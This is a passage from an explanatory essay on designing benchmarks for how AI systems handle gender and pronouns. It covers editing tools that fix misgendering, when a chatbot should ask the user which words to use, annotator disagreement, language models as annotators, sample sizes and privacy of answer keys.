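People also report views without quotation marks, and a program that only replaces words can reverse the meaning. In one sentence from Hossain and colleagues' dataset, the writer said that some people might think of Andreja Pejić, a trans woman, as a man, but disagreed with them. A rule-based editor changed "man" to "woman", so the writer now disagreed that she was a woman. GPT-4 only updated her name. GPT-4 corrected the misgendering in 97% of its edits and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%, while the rule-based editor corrected it in 78.7% and made unnecessary changes in 28.1%. The test texts were mostly single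 sentences, so whole articles could be harder. A test of editing should also report unnecessary changes, because a tool that rewrites everything may remove most misgendering but ruin the text.

### When should a system ask?

A chatbot can also ask the user which words to use. The test should count a question as correct if the answer would change the wording, the text doesn't already contain the answer, and the user probably knows it. Users usually don't know the answer when the question is about a stranger in the news, so the chatbot should instead choose wording that doesn't depend on it.

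In English, a system can use "they" or "my cousin" for the librarian cousin without asking about gender. A system that asks about everyone would never have to guess, but it would be tiresome to use, and some users may not want to disclose a relative's gender. The test should therefore measure how often the system asks unnecessarily. When the system has good reason to ask, the test should supply an answer and check that the system follows it for the rest of the conversation, because otherwise a system could get full marks for asking and then ignoring the answer.

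### When annotators disagree

Even with written rules, annotators will disagree about some items. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, such as those caused by misunderstood instructions, from human label variation, in which people choose different labels for valid reasons. It cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error.

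Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the possible causes with a formula from the theory of measurement. In its simplest form, each label is

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ,

where μ is the true answer, β the error due to the item's difficulty, ρ the annotator's lasting tendency and σ a momentary slip. "My mother said they were tired" is difficult in itself if the text gives no clue to who was tired. An annotator who rejects "they" for every named person has a lasting tendency. One who misreads a name at the end of a long shift has made a slip. To tell a slip from a tendency, the designer needs some people to label the same items twice.

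The formula assumes one true answer per item. Chew and colleagues extend it to tasks where annotators can have different valid answers, and provide a way to check which version fits a dataset better. The extended version suits judgements of "they" for a named person, because these depend on the annotator's own grammar.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, recommend deciding in advance what the question is. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and the spread of answers is the result. In prescriptive annotation, everybody applies the same written rule. A gender benchmark may need both, for different items:

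- "Alex went running with Liz. They fell down. Who fell?" is a question about how people read. Readers are divided even when they know that Alex uses "they", so the designer should keep the spread and accept either reading.
- "Which pronoun does Ana's signature give?" has one answer. If 30% of annotators choose "he", they have made a mistake or the instructions are bad. A system that writes "he" should not get 30% of a point.

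The designer often doesn't know why two people disagreed. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding out. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and labelled the second statement in each pair as true, false or undetermined, given the first. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation.

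In one pair, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "true" and another "false", and both later rejected their own explanations. Two others pointed out that the maximum price can't be inferred from the minimum, and they later stood by that explanation.

Across the dataset, this review reduced the number of different labels from 878 to 749, so the annotators themselves later judged about 15% to be errors. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained. The researchers had chosen items on which people had disagreed before, so the figures don't apply to ordinary text, but much of the disagreement clearly persisted after the review.

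Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping a label only if at least two of the other three annotators approved it, which left 642 labels. This stricter rule would be risky for gender items, because a majority who share the same grammar could reject a reading that is natural to a colleague. It seems better to let annotators withdraw their own readings, and to let the others overrule them only on checkable facts, such as whether an earlier sentence mentions the children.

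### Who should annotate, and can a model do it?

Trained crowdworkers can apply a clear rule. Hossain and colleagues paid workers $16 an hour, required them to pass a test and got 87.4% agreement on whether a text misgendered someone. Their first round went less well. For example, an annotator marked a post as misgendering the actor Ezra Miller because it contained "she", which referred to another user. The researchers rewrote the instructions and discarded the early labels.

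Crowdworkers can't learn from training whether a family is happy with "dad". People with experience of such families are better placed to write the rules and notice implausible items, but they can't decide for Marion. Another trans woman may hate the word, so for items about real people, the best source is the person described.

Relying on the affected community also puts a burden on its members. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, describe annotators spending hours reading about violence and hatred towards their own communities, sometimes without pay. They tested whether GPT-3.5 could replace annotators in extracting stereotypes from survey answers and concluded that it couldn't. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so this result is no longer a good guide to what current models can do.

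Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models and people to estimate what share of a group would find an online comment toxic, and compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of that group. For women's opinions, one estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

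Models did less well at predicting which comments would divide men and non-binary people. The correlation between predicted and real differences was 0.31 for human annotators who belonged to the groups, but only 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the models, including GPT-5.1 when set to reason at length. With less reasoning, GPT-5.1 did about as well as the human annotators. Amin and colleagues think that long reasoning leads models to apply their own definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people think. One model estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, reasoning that the comment wasn't aimed at them, but 89% did.

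A model that labels family words could make a similar mistake by applying a rule that nouns and pronouns must match. Better models may avoid this, but even a perfect estimate of a group's opinion wouldn't show which words a particular person accepts. If a model correctly estimated that most trans women with children accept "dad", the designer still wouldn't know whether Marion does.

Models are more useful for drafting items, finding possible errors and applying written rules to many texts. The designer should compare a sample of the models' labels with human labels, separately for each kind of item. Kotek and colleagues' automatic grader, for instance, was much less reliable on texts without pronouns than it was overall.

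### How many items are enough?

System B was right on 6 of the 15 items with "they", or 40%. If those items are an independent sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%, so B might get most such items wrong or a clear majority right. The margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of items. For a score near 50%, about 96 items give a margin of ten percentage points, and 385 give five. A designer who wants a precise figure for people who use "they" needs hundreds of items about them, however large the rest of the test is.

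A smaller sample may be enough to compare two systems, because both answer the same items. A was right on all nine of the "they" items that B got wrong, and B was never right where A was wrong. If A and B were equally likely to be right on an item that only one of them got right, a split of nine to none in either direction would happen about 0.4% of the time. The fifteen items are therefore convincing evidence that A is better with "they", but they are too few to measure B's accuracy well.

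Items made by swapping 100 names into the same sentence are not independent, and neither are 100 runs of one item. Repeated runs are still worthwhile, but the designer should average them within each item before calculating the uncertainty.

Some researchers leave out scores for very small groups. Felkner and colleagues received too few survey answers about particular groups of Jewish people to report separate results with confidence, though they mention a few as anecdotes. Leaving a group out can hide total failures, so it is usually better to publish the raw count with its interval, such as "0 of 5 correct, 0% to 43%", and say that the sample is too small to rank systems.

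### Privacy

An accurate answer key about real people is also a list of their gender identities, pronouns and sometimes former names. Some of the people Hossain and colleagues surveyed feared that others could use such a database to out or target them. The researchers therefore included only public figures who had openly stated their gender and the words they use for themselves, and prohibited using the data in any system without those people's consent.

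Most test items don't need real people. The designer can describe an invented Marion with any combination of words, and a mistake in her profile harms nobody. If the designer wants to use real families' messages, both the writer and the person described should consent, because a daughter's message about her dad also reveals something about him. Either should be able to withdraw later. Even with the names changed, a message that mentions a small town and an unusual job may identify them.

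Annotators' privacy needs protection too. Publishing every label alongside the annotator's age, country and gender identity could make the only non-binary annotator from a small country easy to identify. The designer can publish the labels without those details, or combine small groups, but both make it harder to study why annotators disagreed.

Sending real profiles to a commercial model for grading gives another company access to them, so the consent form should mention this. Publishing the test openly risks future models training on it. Subramonian and colleagues planned to release their data, but not as plain text, because they didn't want to add examples of misgendering to the web.
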